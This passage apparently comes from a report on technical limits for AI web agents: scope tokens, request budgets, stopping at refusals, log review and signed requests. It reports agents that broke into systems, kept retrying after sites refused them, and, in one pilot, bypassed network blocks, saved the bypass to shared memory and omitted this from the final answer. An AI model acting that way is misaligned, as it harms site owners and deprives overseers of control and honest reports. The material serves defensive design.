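In all three tests, little besides the model's own judgement kept it within bounds. Software outside the model can enforce part of a limit, most simply by comparing every destination with a list.

dos Santos (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, describes such a check in NeuroSploit, an open-source testing tool. The operator issues a signed token that lists the permitted machines, address ranges and beginnings of web addresses, along with the strongest kind of action allowed and the period for which the token is valid. The software compares each action with the token before carrying it out, and nothing that happens during the run can widen the list. The paper's case study is about how the tool grades its findings, so it doesn't show how well the check works.

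A list of allowed systems works well for a test of ten servers but poorly for open research, because nobody knows in advance which sites the student's agent will need. The operator could allow every site that a search engine returns, but that would permit most of the public web.

A list of destinations also doesn't check what the request contains. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was on the right site for its task. A stricter filter that allowed only GET requests, the type browsers use to read pages, would not have stopped the forbidden request in the helpdesk task. That request reassigned the ticket with a GET sent to the same server as the permitted ones. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a purely rule-based check would have to list every forbidden machine, alias, redirect, identity and operation for each task, and would still miss violations that depend on context.

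When an agent asks an archive or a checking service to load a page, the software must check the page's address as well as the address of the archive or service.

Many companies don't yet check an agent's authorisation at the right moment, which is when it attempts a specific action. In a survey commissioned by Cequence (2026), only 34% of organisations did so, and most relied on permissions they had set earlier. Some 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, though more than half of those caught it before it did any damage. The survey covered 202 IT and security leaders, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*. Cequence sells protection against bots and agents, so it benefits when surveys find problems.

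### Counting requests across all of an operator's agents

An operator can limit volume by keeping one counter for each website and having every agent check it before sending a request. With a hypothetical limit of 10,000 requests per site per day, the agents that sent over 200,000 requests to the US Education Department would have stopped after about 5% of them.

The counter has to belong to the operator because an individual agent is hard to define. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that anyone can copy a model, its software or its access key without limit, and that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable.

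A shared budget covers only one operator. Ten operators that each send 10,000 requests send 100,000 between them, and someone who runs a freely downloadable model at home may not count requests at all. A budget also doesn't restrict what the requests contain, so an agent could attempt an injection without exceeding it.

Another kind of limit caps the number of steps in a single task. Jha and colleagues found that errors made runs two to three times as long, and that runs with unsafe actions were longer still. Ending every run that goes far beyond its usual length would therefore prevent some unsafe actions, but in their preliminary analysis it also stopped agents from finishing a lot of legitimate work.

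### Stopping at a login page or a block

Web servers usually send a standard status code when they refuse a request, such as 401 when the visitor must log in or 403 when the page is forbidden. Software between the agent and the web can read the code, block further requests to that site and return the task to the user.

Agents left to themselves often keep trying to get access after a site refuses them. When the site in *Agent Meltdowns* refused GPT-5 because of too many requests, 44 of 72 runs included what the researchers call remote access circumvention, such as retrying repeatedly or trying to reach the content by another route.

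The software that runs an agent also has to let it stop. In a small pilot with Opus 4.8, an agent looking for a file that didn't exist worked out that network rules were blocking it. It stopped and wrote down what it had found. But the user had turned on a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal, so the agent started again. It then bypassed the block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents would read. It mentioned the bypass in its final answer but not the saved instructions.

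HTTP status codes don't reliably show whether a page is restricted. Some sites send a login page with code 200, which means success, and others return 404 to hide a private page. An agent that stopped at every 404 would abandon much harmless work, because dead links are common, but 404 was also the error that triggered most of the web reconnaissance.

A narrower rule might work better. The software could record every link the agent has seen in a search result, on a page or in the user's instructions, and refuse any other address. This would block guessed addresses but still let the agent look for another public copy. It wouldn't restrict what the agent types into search forms, where injection attempts are often made.

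Anthropic added an automatic stop to its security tests after its models broke into real systems during misconfigured tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), a classifier checks whether a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. If so, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. These events are probably easier to recognise than an improper request to a public website, because a sealed test should involve no contact with outsiders.

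Training can make an agent less likely to stop when it is blocked. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where it could succeed by cheating. In simulations, that model was more willing than Anthropic's released models to attack infrastructure and get round safety controls, yet it could still look largely normal in broad safety tests. Developers therefore need to test specifically whether their agents stop when blocked.

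Some developers may not want their agents to obey such a limit. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 16 of 30 agents came with no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how they access the web. One company, BrowserUse, advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems.

### Reading the logs

A log reader like the one in *ScopeBench* can find violations that no list anticipates, but it produces too many false alarms when violations are rare. In the audit, it caught every violation the expert found and, after adjustment for how the sample was drawn, wrongly flagged 9.5% of clean runs. Suppose an operator has a million runs, and one in 1,000 contains a violation:

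real alerts: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000
false alerts: 999,000 × 0.095 ≈ 95,000

About 99% of the alerts would be false. But ordinary tasks should be easier to judge than ones designed to tempt the agent. Jha and colleagues' method wrongly flagged about 0.25% of error-free runs. That rate would produce roughly 2,500 false alerts alongside the 1,000 real ones, which a large developer could manage.

The reader also needs to know what counts as a violation. Caldwell and colleagues wrote a detailed guide for each task, which nobody will do for every question a user types. Even with the guides, their five human annotators agreed unanimously on only 68 of 100 runs.

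The log must come from the software that runs the agent, because agents' own reports leave so much out. NeuroSploit protects its log with a chain of fingerprints, in which each new fingerprint depends on the latest record and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the new record, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. If someone alters an old record, the later fingerprints no longer match. The chain can't reveal an action that the software never recorded.

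Reviewing logs afterwards also doesn't prevent the first contact. AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, and its staff found out on 28 July because general security monitoring detected an unusual data transfer. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. In Cequence's survey, only 32% of organisations could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes.

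### Telling the owners

Telling owners that an agent has contacted their systems can't prevent the contact, but it lets them check for damage, and they may have no other way to find out. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, before publishing its account. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agent had left behind and informed the users it had dealt with. OpenAI was much slower to report the Medicare breach.

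An operator can only report what it has detected, so notice has all the weaknesses of log review. It also needs a threshold, because if developers wrote to owners about every mistyped address, the owners would soon ignore the messages, much as administrators learn to ignore scan alarms. Unrequested contact at level 5 or above seems a sensible starting threshold. The notice would include the time and content of each request so that the owner could find it in the server's logs.

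### How a site can recognise an agent

A site can't rely on the name a visitor gives, but if an operator publishes its agents' addresses, the site can check whether a request came from one of them. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports that the security company Radware recommends such checks, because agents prove their identity in different ways and attackers will imitate whichever agent is easiest to fake. But an agent that works through the user's browser, as Perplexity's does, has the same address as the user.

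Signed requests avoid this problem. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a method that the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a fixed location on its website. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's location. The site receiving the request fetches the public key and checks the signature, which nobody could have produced without the private key. The document is still a draft, though it has more standing than the individual proposal it replaced.

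Like the probing.txt file of RFC 9511, a valid signature identifies the sender but doesn't show its intent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes that an ordinary script can also use an agent's authenticated identity. Other proposals would have agents state more about themselves. Another IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file giving the operator's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that each request should declare the agent's intent and the user it represents. Owners could hold an operator to a stated rate, but they would have to take a stated intent on trust.

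Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six explicitly used names like those of an ordinary Chrome browser, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

According to Cequence figures reported by Infosecurity Magazine, the company blocked 37,917 visits between 16 May and 15 November 2026 from bots that falsely used AI agents' names while looking for keys, configuration files and administrators' pages. These visits rose from fewer than 30 a day in May to a peak of about 1,450 in mid-October. Of all the visits that claimed to come from Perplexity's agents, 63% were of this kind, but they came from impostors and are not evidence of how Perplexity's own agents behave.

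Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) gives a larger example from the same company. In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular agent. The visits came from attackers testing stolen passwords, and every one went to the login page and failed.

The article also describes the opposite case, a new personal agent that visited a telephone company's sites up to 32,000 times a day while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. A browser update exposed it, because nearly all of its traffic switched to the new version within about 48 hours, while customers took about two weeks. The telephone company judged the visits harmless and let them continue.

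Cequence's figures come from its customers' sites and depend on its own judgement of which visitors are fake, so they can't show how common the practice is across the web. Cequence also sells what it recommends, which is judging visitors by their behaviour, but the advice is still sound for visitors that don't sign their requests.

Signing would let honest operators distinguish their agents from these impostors. It would also let sites block those agents, as Amazon wanted to do with Perplexity's. As long as an unsigned agent can pass for a person, its operator has a commercial reason not to sign, unless sites offer signed agents better access or a law requires signing.
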